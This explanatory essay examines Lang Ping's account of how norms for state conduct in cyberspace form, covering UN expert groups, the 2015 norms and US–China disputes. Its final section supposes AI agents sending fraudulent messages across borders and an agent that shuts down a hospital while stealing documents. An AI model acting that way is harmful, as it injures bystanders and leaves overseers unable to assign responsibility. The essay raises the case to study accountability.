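# Lang Ping on how international order and norms form in cyberspace

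## Who Lang Ping is and why cyberspace lacks agreed rules

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international politics who writes on how states agree or fail to agree on rules for cyberspace, meaning the world's computer networks and what people, companies and governments do through them. Lang works at the Institute of World Economics and Politics in Beijing, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and is not the famous Chinese volleyball player and coach of the same name. Lang studies why governments still have no general treaty on what one state may do to another's networks, after more than twenty years of discussing state conduct in cyberspace at the United Nations.

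In September 2022 Lang headed the institute's national security division. A June 2026 author note in a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University lists Lang as senior fellow and director of the Security Studies Division, which is very likely the same job translated differently. As a CASS scholar, Lang does not speak for the Chinese government, though both prefer the United Nations as the main place to make rules.

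The road comparison, the classes of threat and the telegraph comparison discussed in this section all come from a journal article that Lang published in 2014. Lang also sat on the ten-member expert panel for version 3.0 of Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2021), or *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which eight Chinese institutions launched together. Because it is a collective text, it is weak evidence for what any one panellist thinks. *Virtual defense* (Lang, 2022), a short opinion article for the newspaper China Daily, explains why the negotiations had become so hard. *科技企业与网络空间国际秩序构建* ("Tech Enterprises and the Construction of International Order in Cyberspace"), by Yang Le and Lang (2024), compares how Microsoft, Siemens and Huawei promote security norms.

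Lang has since also written about artificial intelligence. *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial* (Lang, 2025), the Portuguese version of an essay for a Chinese journal, surveys attempts to govern AI internationally. The translator calls Lang an "associate researcher", a lower rank than the Chinese and English listings give. In a 2026 article, Lang and Zhang Mengxi, a doctoral student, classify 911 publications on AI from seven Western think tanks.

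### Open roads and no traffic code

In 2014 Lang compared cyberspace to a network of open roads with fast traffic and no common traffic code. The comparison is helpful partly because "traffic code" covers several things that people treat as one when they talk about international rules.

A driver who slows down to let another car merge is following a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. Norms need not be legally binding. A rule is more exact because it specifies what to do in a stated situation ("keep to the right"), and it can appear in a voluntary code or a statute. Law adds obligation, and the international law that binds states comes mostly from treaties they have joined and from custom, a general practice they follow because they believe the law requires it. A state that breaks international law owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with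 countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. Ignoring a voluntary norm risks criticism or an unfriendly but lawful response, such as the expulsion of the state's diplomats. Lang uses the word "norm" more loosely and also writes of "legally binding norms" in the 2022 article, so in Lang's writing the word alone does not show whether a text has legal force.

Cyberspace does have some agreed rules. Data cross borders billions of times a second because engineers long ago agreed on common protocols. Geng Zhao's *网络空间技术标准建设及其对国际宏观规则制定的启示* (2021) examines technical standards and what rule-makers might learn from them. It contrasts the success of these standards with the trouble over what Geng calls macro rules, which govern the conduct of states. There Geng finds weak enforcement, weak binding force and rival negotiating bodies.

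Huang Zhixiong, in *国际法在网络空间的适用* ("The Application of International Law in Cyberspace"), describes an agreement in principle, reached since 2013, that international law applies online. States still disagree about which parts apply and how. By Huang's account, the United States and other Western countries stress existing law, especially human rights law and the law on the use of force. Huang wants existing law applied cautiously and sees a growing need for new rules written for cyberspace.

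Traffic law also depends on a camera or a witness being able to identify the car that ran the light. In cyberspace, attribution (establishing who carried out an operation) is slow and open to dispute, because attackers route their work through other people's machines and can copy one another's tools. Lang's first reason for the lack of agreed rules, given in 2022, is that the internet's designers did not build it for security, its users can stay anonymous, and victims struggle to trace attacks, all of which makes international law hard to apply. The next reason is political, because new norms need the consent of the major powers, which have unequal strengths in the internet sector and different interests. Governments must also balance their own role against that of companies and other non-state actors, and security against economic development.

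Most of the negotiation has taken place in two United Nations bodies. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was a series of expert groups, each drawn from a limited number of states. In remarks published with Wang Jun, the Chinese computer scientist Fang Binxing describes it as a group of 15 states that began work in 2004 to study threats to information security and cooperative measures against them. Later rounds had up to 25 members. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which first met in 2019, covered the same subject but was open to every member state. The main product of these talks, a set of 11 norms from 2015, is voluntary. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a successor called the Global Mechanism was launched in 2026.

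### Four classes of threat

Lang's 2014 article sorts the dangers of cyberspace into organised cybercrime, cyberterrorism, lower-level conflict between states, and cyberwar. The examples here are not Lang's, and most are more recent than the article.

Organised cybercrime is theft and extortion by groups that run it as a business. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

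Cyberterrorism is harder to illustrate, because terrorist groups have mostly used the internet to recruit, raise money and spread fear, and have rarely caused physical harm through it. The case of Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, comes close. In 2015 he broke into an American retailer's server, picked out the details of some 1,300 military and government employees and passed them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets. Malaysia arrested him and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

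Lower-level conflict between states includes espionage and sabotage short of war. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

There is no agreed example of a cyberwar in the strict sense of a war fought through networks. The closest cases are cyber operations that accompany ordinary wars. As Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Western governments later blamed Russia. Even after that, Lang judged that cyberattacks had not crossed the red lines of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security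 Council's approval. Lang called the condition of cyberspace a "cold peace".

Lang expects states to cooperate against criminals and terrorists but to compete in low-level conflict and in war. Ransomware gangs and terrorist cells are outsiders to the society of states. Almost any government can become their victim, and few governments lose anything when their members are imprisoned. In espionage, sabotage and war, the states are themselves the attackers, and a rule against an attack would deprive each of them of a weapon it may want. Lang makes the same distinction in the essay on AI, describing disinformation campaigns and automated cyberattacks as a challenge that all states share. In military matters, Lang writes, governments often put national competitiveness and deterrence first, which weakens their readiness to take part in global governance at all.

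The expectation has held up rather well on crime. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, a binding treaty of the kind states have not managed to write for their own conduct. But crime and statecraft are harder to separate than a fourfold list suggests. North Korea's government uses its own hackers to steal cryptocurrency, a criminal method that serves state policy. Russian-speaking ransomware gangs have operated for years with little trouble from the Russian authorities so long as their victims were abroad, and a government that finds such a gang convenient has a motive not to cooperate. UN members have also failed for decades to agree on a general definition of terrorism, because some states may see resistance fighters where others see terrorists.

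There is an exception on the competitive side too. In September 2015 the presidents of China and the United States agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies, an activity that falls squarely within low-level conflict. Observers dispute how long and how fully China kept the agreement. Since the two rivals did reach one, Lang's division is best read as a claim about where agreement comes more easily, not as a forecast that rivals will never agree on anything in the competitive half.

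### The telegraph comparison

Lang compares cyberspace to the nineteenth-century telegraph, which also spread before countries had agreed on common rules. The first telegraph networks were national, and their equipment and codes did not match. At many borders, a clerk had to write the message out and pass it to a colleague on the other side, who sent it on through the neighbouring country's system. The lack of common rules hurt everyone, so in 1865 twenty European states met in Paris, signed a convention that set such rules, and founded the International Telegraph Union, now the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. By Lang's comparison, cyberspace may be at the stage the telegraph was at before 1865.

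The telegraph states faced a problem of compatibility. Suppose two states must each choose between systems A and B, and each gains 2 if they choose the same system and 0 if they don't. Once both have chosen A, neither can do better by switching alone. No one has to enforce such an agreement, because a state that breaks it cuts itself off from the other.

Suppose instead that each state must decide whether to plant hidden access in the other's power grid for use in a future crisis. If both abstain, each gets 2. If both plant, each gets 1. If only one plants, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a state does better by planting (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so both plant and each gets 1, although both would prefer that neither had planted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise to abstain does not change these numbers.

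These incentives can change if the two states face the choice repeatedly and an exposed breach ends restraint for good, because each state then has future gains to lose. Let *d* be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one, and *p* the chance in each round that the victim finds the access and names the right culprit. With the payoffs above, abstaining is better only if *d*(1 + *p*) is at least 1. If attribution is certain, a state must value the next round at least half as much as this one. If the victim identifies the culprit one time in four, the minimum rises to four fifths. The numbers are invented, but they show why Lang was right to put anonymity and tracing first among the obstacles, because weak attribution removes the main reason states would have to keep a security rule.

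The telegraph union solved the problem of getting messages across borders, but it never claimed to limit what states could do to communications for their security or in war. The 1865 convention let each government stop any private telegram it thought dangerous to the security of the state. An 1884 convention protected undersea cables but expressly left states at war free to do as they liked. In August 1914, within hours of going to war with Germany, Britain began cutting Germany's undersea telegraph cables, even though both countries belonged to the union.

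Geng is more hopeful, and thinks that the makers of rules for states could learn from the organisations that write technical standards, which have experience, mature management and efficient ways of working together. Perhaps they could, but Geng credits common standards partly to a single, integrated global industrial chain. Such a chain is a reason to want compatibility, but it doesn't give intelligence services a reason to stop spying.

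Even compatibility has become more political. Lang noted in 2022 that disputes over internet standards were increasing, and cited as an example New IP, a proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocol. Huawei and its Chinese partners had taken the proposal to the International Telecommunication Union, which grew out of the 1865 agreement, and Western governments and engineers opposed it there.

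Some security problems do resemble those of the telegraph, though. Every state that uses the internet depends on the systems that direct its traffic and translate its addresses, so an attack on those systems could easily hurt the attacker too. Governments also need to know whom to call to warn each other about an incident, and both sides benefit when the contact details are right. In a 2022 article, Lang calls for a tacit understanding that would keep the internet connected and shield it from geopolitical conflict. The 1865 telegraph agreement is a good precedent for that, but it is much less useful for Stuxnet, where the attackers gained by doing what a rule would have forbidden.

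## How a norm forms among states and companies

In December 1997, more than 120 governments signed a ban on anti-personnel mines, though the mines are cheap and armies find them useful. Six private organisations had begun campaigning for a ban only five years earlier. Lang's 2014 article draws on a theory of how such norms form, which the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998).

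### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs (states, organisations or companies that try to persuade others to adopt a norm) argue that a practice most governments accept is wrong. For example, armies had seen landmines as a way to guard a perimeter, until campaigners talked about the farmers and children whom the mines kept killing after the soldiers had left.

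Once the entrepreneurs have won over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third of all states. It also matters which states join, because some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Many norms never reach the tipping point. When one does, a cascade follows, in which governments join quickly because they want other states to regard them as respectable, rather than because the entrepreneurs have persuaded them. They may sign without any pressure from their own citizens. Once the norm is internalised, officials and soldiers comply out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

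Lang takes two conditions for the first stage from this theory. Norm entrepreneurs must persuade others, and they need a platform, meaning an organisation or forum that gives them an audience. The choice of platform can decide the result. The campaigners against mines first worked through United Nations talks on conventional weapons, where any government could block agreement, and in 1996 those talks produced only weak restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they had a full ban within fourteen months.

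In 2014 Lang placed cyberspace at the first stage, emergence. Several norm entrepreneurs were already active. The Council of Europe had sponsored a convention on cybercrime, NATO had funded a group of experts to write the *Tallinn Manual* on the law of cyberwar, and China and Russia, with Central Asian partners, had proposed a code of conduct for information security. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) classes all these efforts as norm-making among like-minded states. That reasonably explains why cyberspace had not moved past emergence, because each text had support on its own side but neither side had persuaded the other.

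It is harder to tell how far cyberspace has moved since. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), based on a workshop of diplomats, company security officers and academics, points out that states hide what they do online. So nobody can measure whether governments follow a norm or merely aspire to it. A government that has given up landmines can blow up its stockpile in front of witnesses, but it has no comparable way to show that it has stopped breaking into networks.

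### From an indictment to an understanding

Lang sees states bargaining at three levels: the technical running of the internet, military security, and responses to particular incidents. At the third level, they need no treaty or conference. One government accuses another, the accused retaliates, and each learns what its rival will tolerate. Lang expected this to produce tacit limits that would become custom through repeated practice.

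Lang's example is a criminal case that the US Justice Department announced on 19 May 2014. The department charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, with breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. Prosecutors said one officer stole pipe designs from the nuclear company Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm over building power plants. The United States had never before charged another state's personnel with hacking American businesses.

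The first effect of the indictment was to close one of the few platforms the two governments had for discussing cyber issues. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group that was less than a year old. Zhou Qi and Wang Xiaofeng (2013), in *网络安全与中美新型大国关系* ("Cybersecurity and the New Type of Great-Power Relations between China and the United States"), describe the group's first meeting, in Washington in July 2013, where officials discussed international rules for cyberspace as well as bilateral cooperation.

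They also disagreed about what counted as wrongdoing. American officials held that a state may spy for its own security but may not steal secrets for its companies. Many in China thought this distinction served American interests. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had begun to expose the scale of American surveillance, and later leaks showed that it had reached Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. Neither side persuaded the other in the year between the first leaks and the indictment, a period that Zhu Qichao (2014), in *中美网络安全战略博弈* ("The US–China Strategic Contest over Cybersecurity"), describes as a long-distance slanging match that had become white-hot.

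Sixteen months later, in September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama made their promise about trade secrets. It extended to theft that either government knowingly supported, but only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise therefore did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft of some 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials also blamed on China.

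In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. In late August the American press reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. After this threat, Xi sent a senior security official to Washington shortly before his own state visit.

The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the indictment. A government gains from stealing secrets as long as their value to it is greater than the penalty for exposure multiplied by the probability that the victim identifies it. The indictment showed that this probability was higher than Chinese officials may have assumed, since prosecutors could name individual officers. But the penalty was still small, mainly that five men could no longer travel safely to the United States. Sanctions on large exporters would have made it much larger.

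Evidence of conduct since then partly supports Lang. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that network break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The fall began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. That timing fits Lang's account, in which rivals adjust to each other's reactions without a written rule. It also fits a more mundane explanation that FireEye raised, which is that Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under tighter control.

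The restraint did not last, if American prosecutors are right. In December 2018 they charged two men, who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. American officials called it a breach of the 2015 promise, and China denied involvement. The earlier fall may also have been smaller than it looked, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and many analysts think the work passed from army units that were easy to detect to more careful hackers at the ministry.

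The promise spread fast. China made a similar one to Britain in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted the same standard that November, which looks like the start of a cascade. But custom in the legal sense needs both general practice and a sense of legal duty, and neither is visible here. China's denials are some evidence that it accepts the norm, since a government that denies stealing at least accepts that stealing would be wrong. Lang's account predicted well how this limit would begin, but nothing so far shows that such limits become settled. This one was also never tacit, because the two presidents announced it in public under threat of sanctions. By 2022 Lang too was recommending something more explicit, a negative list of acts that states must not commit.

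### Rules that solve problems and rules that divide gains

Lang's 2022 article helps explain why a limit like this one is fragile. Lang describes two logics behind rule-making for cyberspace. Under the technical logic, governments make rules to solve security problems caused by technology. Under the geopolitical logic, they do so to distribute interests among themselves and shape the international order.

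The same rule can serve both purposes. Suppose governments agree that all equipment for mobile networks must pass a security test. Everybody gains if the test catches flaws, but whoever writes it could make the manufacturer's home country one of the criteria, which would shift a great deal of business from one country to another. The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets can be read the same way. It sounds neutral, but it most benefits the country whose companies have the most secrets to steal, which in 2015 was the United States.

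Lang thinks the geopolitical logic is now overriding market efficiency and working against economies of scale, which the article treats as the driving force of the digital economy. Lang cites four new political blocs as evidence: an alliance of "techno-democracies" known as the T-12, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, and the I2U2 group of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The list isn't strong evidence, because the T-12 was a proposal that never became an organisation and much of I2U2's business has concerned food and energy. All four also include the United States, although the code of conduct that China and Russia put forward with their neighbours fits Lang's definition of the geopolitical logic just as well.

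### Three companies as norm entrepreneurs

Governments' failure to agree on rules has left room for technology firms, and CyberScoop's *Hoping to fill a global void, private companies push for ‘cyber norms’* describes them joining together to promote such rules. In their 2024 article, Lang and the lead author, Yang Le, who studies internet governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ask how much such firms can change. They chose Microsoft, Siemens and Huawei as what they call a spectrum of cases, which differ in home country, way of promoting norms and degree of success. The details given here of how each company promoted norms come from the companies' own texts and from public events, not from Yang and Lang.

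Microsoft has addressed its proposals mainly to governments. Its white paper *From Articulation to Implementation* sorts proposed norms into offensive, defensive and industry norms, and proposes defining each by its actors, objectives, actions and impacts. In 2017 the company announced its most ambitious idea, a treaty to protect civilians from attacks by states, especially in peacetime. Microsoft acknowledged in *Creating a Digital Geneva Convention* that the challenges would be formidable, and governments have not opened negotiations.

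The company then turned to its peers. The result was the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which Microsoft, Facebook and more than thirty other firms pledged to protect all customers and not to help any government mount a cyberattack (World Economic Forum, *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks*, 2018). Microsoft also backed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration of principles that France launched in November 2018. For the July 2022 session of the UN's Open-Ended Working Group, it submitted written answers to the chair's questions and comments on the draft progress report (Microsoft, 2022), though only states could decide what the group adopted.

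Siemens, the German engineering company, started with industry, signing a Charter of Trust with eight partners at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018. According to the charter's Chinese text, each company should appoint a chief information security officer and each government a responsible authority. Companies, and governments where necessary, should also set mandatory requirements to protect every layer of the "internet of things", the billions of machines and devices connected to networks. In 2019 Siemens began writing minimum security requirements into its contracts with new suppliers.

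Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had a different problem, because foreign governments suspected the company itself. It promoted testing as the way to judge equipment, whatever country it comes from, and offered its own products for inspection. In 2010 it opened a centre in the English town of Banbury where staff examined its equipment under the supervision of British officials. In a 2019 report, the officials severely criticised the quality of Huawei's software but did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks. Six months later Britain ordered the equipment removed by 2027, after new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips it needed.

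Yang and Lang conclude from their comparison that the companies leading the promotion of norms have developed mature ways to do it but have trouble getting the rest of the industry to follow. For example, the first signatories of the Tech Accord did not include Apple, Amazon, Google's parent company, or any Chinese or Russian firm.

They also find that companies do better with norms for industry to carry out than with norms for states. One reason is that Siemens can use its contracts to refuse business to suppliers that ignore its requirements, whereas Microsoft has no such leverage over an army. Another advantage, according to Geng, is that non-state actors control the internet's core resources. It also helps that companies tend to ask one another for profitable measures. Siemens and its partners say in the charter that people will not accept digital technology they don't trust, so better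 security should help them sell more products. Their task is more like that of the telegraph states, which all gained from common rules, than like stopping a spy agency.

Yang and Lang find that corporate norms can enter negotiations led by states but are vulnerable to digital competition and geopolitics. The Paris Call supports both points. Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* records that about 80 states and more than 700 companies had endorsed it by late 2021. That is well over a third of the world's governments, which would put it past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point on numbers alone, but China and Russia were not among them. Huawei's experience in Britain shows the vulnerability more starkly, since years of inspection made little difference once Washington had acted.

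Three cases can't support much generalisation. Huawei differs from Microsoft in nationality, line of business and methods, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the difference in results. Yang and Lang draw a suitably modest conclusion, that companies still have limited power to change the international order on their own. They think it is more promising for companies and states to link their norms and promote them together.

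### Norms as continuing processes

Finnemore returned to the subject in 2016 with Duncan Hollis, an American professor of international law. They complain that most people working on norms for cyberspace treat them as products, debating what the text should say and neglecting how the norm will work once it exists. In their view, a norm's future depends partly on who accepts it and where. The same wording will work differently if governments adopt it at the United Nations than if engineers adopt it in a trade association.

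Finnemore and Hollis open with a dispute from February 2016, when an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that this would weaken encryption for everyone. The government dropped the case after it hired someone else to open the phone. Nobody agreed on a rule, but the dispute led many people to consider what a company in Apple's position ought to do. Finnemore and Hollis see that kind of argument as part of how norms form.

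Finnemore and Hollis name incentives, persuasion and socialisation as three tools for spreading a norm. All three appear in the case of the 2015 promise. The threat of sanctions was an incentive. American officials had spent years trying to persuade China that theft for commercial gain is different from spying. Socialisation means that a government adopts a norm because the states it wants to belong with have done so, and the G20 statement made that more likely. Finnemore and Hollis also say that a norm's promoters can graft it onto an existing institution, as governments did when they added hacking software to the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, or build a new forum.

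Much of this is compatible with Lang's account. Lang holds that a norm needs a platform, which is a version of the choice between old institutions and new ones. Finnemore and Hollis hold that norms can begin in changed habits as well as in the work of norm entrepreneurs, which is close to Lang's idea of limits that states repeatedly observe in practice.

They disagree about whether norms ever become settled. Finnemore and Hollis doubt that states can fix any set of expectations for cyberspace, because people keep reinterpreting norms as new cases and technologies appear, and they think failure may be the most common outcome. The later history of the landmine ban supports their view. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, although the ban had seemed as thoroughly internalised in Europe as any norm. But they did so because they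 feared Russia, so an explanation of why the norm weakened has to include the balance of power, as Lang would expect.

The other main difference is power. Finnemore and Hollis treat states as one group of actors among several and do not favour any one route to a norm. Lang argues that the major powers have to agree before international norms can be established. This is too strong as a general claim, because the landmine treaty changed what most armies do even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. It is more convincing for cyberspace, because the same three powers are among the most active in cyber operations. That makes them critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and a ban without them would protect very little.

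Among Western specialists, Ruhl and colleagues also list the lack of cooperation between great powers as one of the main weaknesses of current efforts, along with the lack of clear incentives to comply. But they recommend a different approach from Lang, who wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Participants in their workshop welcomed the spread of separate forums for states, experts and companies because it brought in more people.

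## What the United Nations talks have produced

The United Nations, which Lang wants to be the main channel for making rules, first took up the security of computer networks in 1998. Its members have since agreed on eleven voluntary norms, on the principle that international law applies online, and on a permanent forum for further talks. They have not agreed on any binding rule about what one state may do to another's networks in peacetime.

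### Russia's resolution and America's change of mind

Lang's 2014 article divides the early history into three phases, according to how governments treated a resolution that Russia brought to the General Assembly in 1998. The resolution asked for little more than states' views on information security, and at first the Assembly adopted it every year without a vote.

The second phase began in 2005, when the United States cast the only vote against Russia's resolution. Over the following years, the number of co-sponsors grew to 30. The first GGE also ended in 2005, without a report. Its experts disagreed, among other things, about whether security threats could include the content of information or only attacks on the networks that carry it.

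In 2010, the start of Lang's third phase, the United States became a co-sponsor of the resolution. Analysts usually link the change to President Obama's attempt to repair relations with Russia, and to the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, which made it harder to treat the subject as a police matter. The resolution did not commit governments to any particular conduct, so sponsoring it showed only that a government was willing to talk. The second GGE also produced the first agreed report in 2010.

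### What the 2013 report settled

The third GGE, whose 15 members included China, Russia and the United States, reported in 2013. Lang read the report as leaving open whether existing international law applies in cyberspace. The text does not support this reading, since paragraph 19 states that "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". In paragraph 16, the experts left for further study how norms derived from that law apply to the conduct of states. Lang's summary closely follows the passages on further study, sovereignty and responsibility for wrongful acts, but omits paragraph 19.

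The members of the next GGE took the sentence literally, writing in 2015 that the earlier report had declared international law applicable (United Nations, paragraph 24). Huang also dates the agreement in principle to 2013.

Suppose one state's hackers open the gates of a dam in another state and drown a village. If the Charter applies, this is already an illegal use of force, and the victim can say so without a new treaty. If the hackers instead wipe a bank's records and nobody is hurt, lawyers disagree about whether that is force, and the 2013 report does not settle the question. Lang was wrong about cases like the dam, but Lang's doubt is reasonable for cases like the bank, which most real operations more closely resemble. By 2022 Lang was arguing, more defensibly, that the technical features of cyberspace make international law difficult to apply.

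### The eleven norms of 2015

Experts from 20 states wrote the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which is still the main text on how states should behave. It recommends that states should:

- (a) cooperate on measures that make networks more stable and secure;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
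- (d) exchange information and help one another prosecute terrorists and criminals;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
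- (i) take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain secure, and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
- (j) encourage people to report software flaws, and share the remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, which repair the damage after attacks, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Only norms (c), (f) and (k) are about what states should not do. Most of the others involve helping other states or following good security practices. These are easier to agree on because a government gives up much less by reporting a software flaw than by renouncing a weapon. Even these measures cost money, and the experts accepted that developing countries might need more capacity before they could comply.

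Paragraph 10 also limits the report's effect by leaving states free to do whatever international law otherwise permits. A government that considers an operation legal can therefore carry it out without admitting that it has broken a norm. Since the experts had not settled how the law applies, governments have a good deal of freedom to decide what is legal.

### Critical infrastructure as a test

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water and hospitals. In 2014 Lang hoped states could agree to ban attacks on at least some of it. Norm (f) followed within about a year. The United States had wanted the norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, and both China and Russia had experts in the group that accepted it.

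On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the report. A United Nations (2021) draft from the first OEWG describes this as a decision by consensus, so support for the norms had grown from 20 states to the whole membership in six months. On the same day, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied involvement.

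Other members of the 2015 group have faced accusations too. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed malicious code inside Russia's electricity grid, which President Trump denied. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they said worked for the Chinese state, had hidden in the networks of American energy, water and transport systems so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

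Cutting off electricity plainly impairs infrastructure under norm (f), but hidden access that nobody has yet used does not, so the norm leaves out the choice that traps both players in the power-grid game described earlier. It also gives limited protection in war, when a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target. Because the norm only covers acts that already breach a state's legal obligations, it emphasizes existing law more than it prohibits anything new.

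It is hard to say whether the norm has prevented anything. Hackers have rarely caused large blackouts, but technical difficulty and fear of retaliation could explain that without any norm. Outside open war, governments accused of such attacks generally deny them rather than argue that power grids are fair targets, which suggests they accept the norm at least in public. Governments reached the agreement Lang hoped for in the 2014 article, but it is much weaker than a ban.

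### The failure of 2017 and the move to larger groups

A fifth GGE, with 25 members, tried to say more about how international law applies but ended in June 2017 without a report. Western experts wanted the text to confirm that states may defend themselves against a sufficiently serious cyberattack, may take countermeasures against lesser ones, and must obey the law of armed conflict if they fight. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Observers believed that Russia and China agreed with Cuba.

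Both sides had reasonable worries. The law of armed conflict protects civilians, and a government that refuses to affirm it may want to act without its limits. But a right to retaliate most benefits the states that are best at identifying attackers and most able to punish them, above all the United States. The legal disagreement followed the distribution of power fairly closely.

In 2018 Russia proposed a group open to every UN member, the OEWG, and the United States proposed another GGE. The Assembly approved both. Both groups reached consensus, though they could easily have produced rival sets of rules. The OEWG adopted its report in March 2021, and the last GGE issued its own that May (United Nations, 2021). The GGE got past the 2017 dispute by noting that the law of armed conflict applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not encourage conflict.

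Four of the six GGEs and both OEWGs agreed on reports, according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*. The second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, and heard 3,210 statements from states over eleven sessions. It agreed on a final report in July 2025.

The most practical result was a worldwide directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, which UN experts had recommended in 2015. States also agreed to continue the talks under a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, so that they would no longer need to negotiate a new mandate every few years. Some states wanted to carry out the existing norms, while others wanted new or binding rules. States agreed that international law applies to cyberspace but still disagreed about how, including on sovereignty and the use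 of force, which is roughly where they had stood after the 2013 report.

The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July, under Egriselda López of El Salvador. It was still settling its procedures, according to the meeting summary in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. López named Australia and Egypt to lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on building countries' capacity to protect it. Many delegations welcomed the choices, but others, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that members should make such appointments by election or consensus. Delegates also discussed the norms and international law, and named ransomware and attacks on essential services among their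 main worries. López spent the autumn preparing the thematic groups' work and sent out guiding questions in November.

Lang's 2022 article discusses the GGE but leaves out the OEWG, although the last GGE had ended more than a year earlier. The omission matters for Lang's claim that major powers must agree before international norms can exist. Smaller states can change the agenda in an open group, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli describe how assistance to countries with weak defences became a priority across all of the OEWG's work. But the OEWG decided by consensus, so any major power could still block a binding rule.

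### Why no binding rules followed

Lang wrote in 2022 that governments had settled the easier problems and were left with the hard ones. Lang gave three reasons, the first of which is technical and includes the difficulty of attribution. An investigator has to find the machine behind an attack, then the people who used it, and then the government, if any, that they worked for. The 2015 experts warned that the fact that an operation appears to come from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state (United Nations).

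Cai Cuihong (2026), a professor at Fudan University, argues in *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型* ("The Ontological Reconstruction of Cyberspace and the Transformation of Governance in the Age of AI") that AI agents make responsibility even harder to assign. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. Cai imagines a case in which they generate the crucial steps. A model runs on a cloud platform in country A, uses data from country B and works through an intermediary in country C. It sends fraudulent messages to people in country D, which eventually trigger abnormal trades on an exchange in country E.

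A court trying to establish where the crime happened and who committed it would find a path through five countries and a mixture of people and software. Cai expects several states to claim some cases and none to claim others, and doubts that better legal texts alone can fix this. Cai would regulate earlier, for example by requiring models that outsiders can audit.

Criminals have long routed attacks through machines in several places, so the use of five countries in this example is not new. A government whose intelligence service sent out an AI agent would also not escape responsibility merely because no officer typed the commands. But norm (f) concerns activity that "intentionally" damages infrastructure, and norm (c) applies to states that "knowingly" allow misuse of their territory. If an agent sent to steal documents shuts down a hospital on its way, the government behind it can say that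 it neither intended nor knew of the damage. Investigators would then have to establish who the officials were, what they had asked for and what they could have foreseen.

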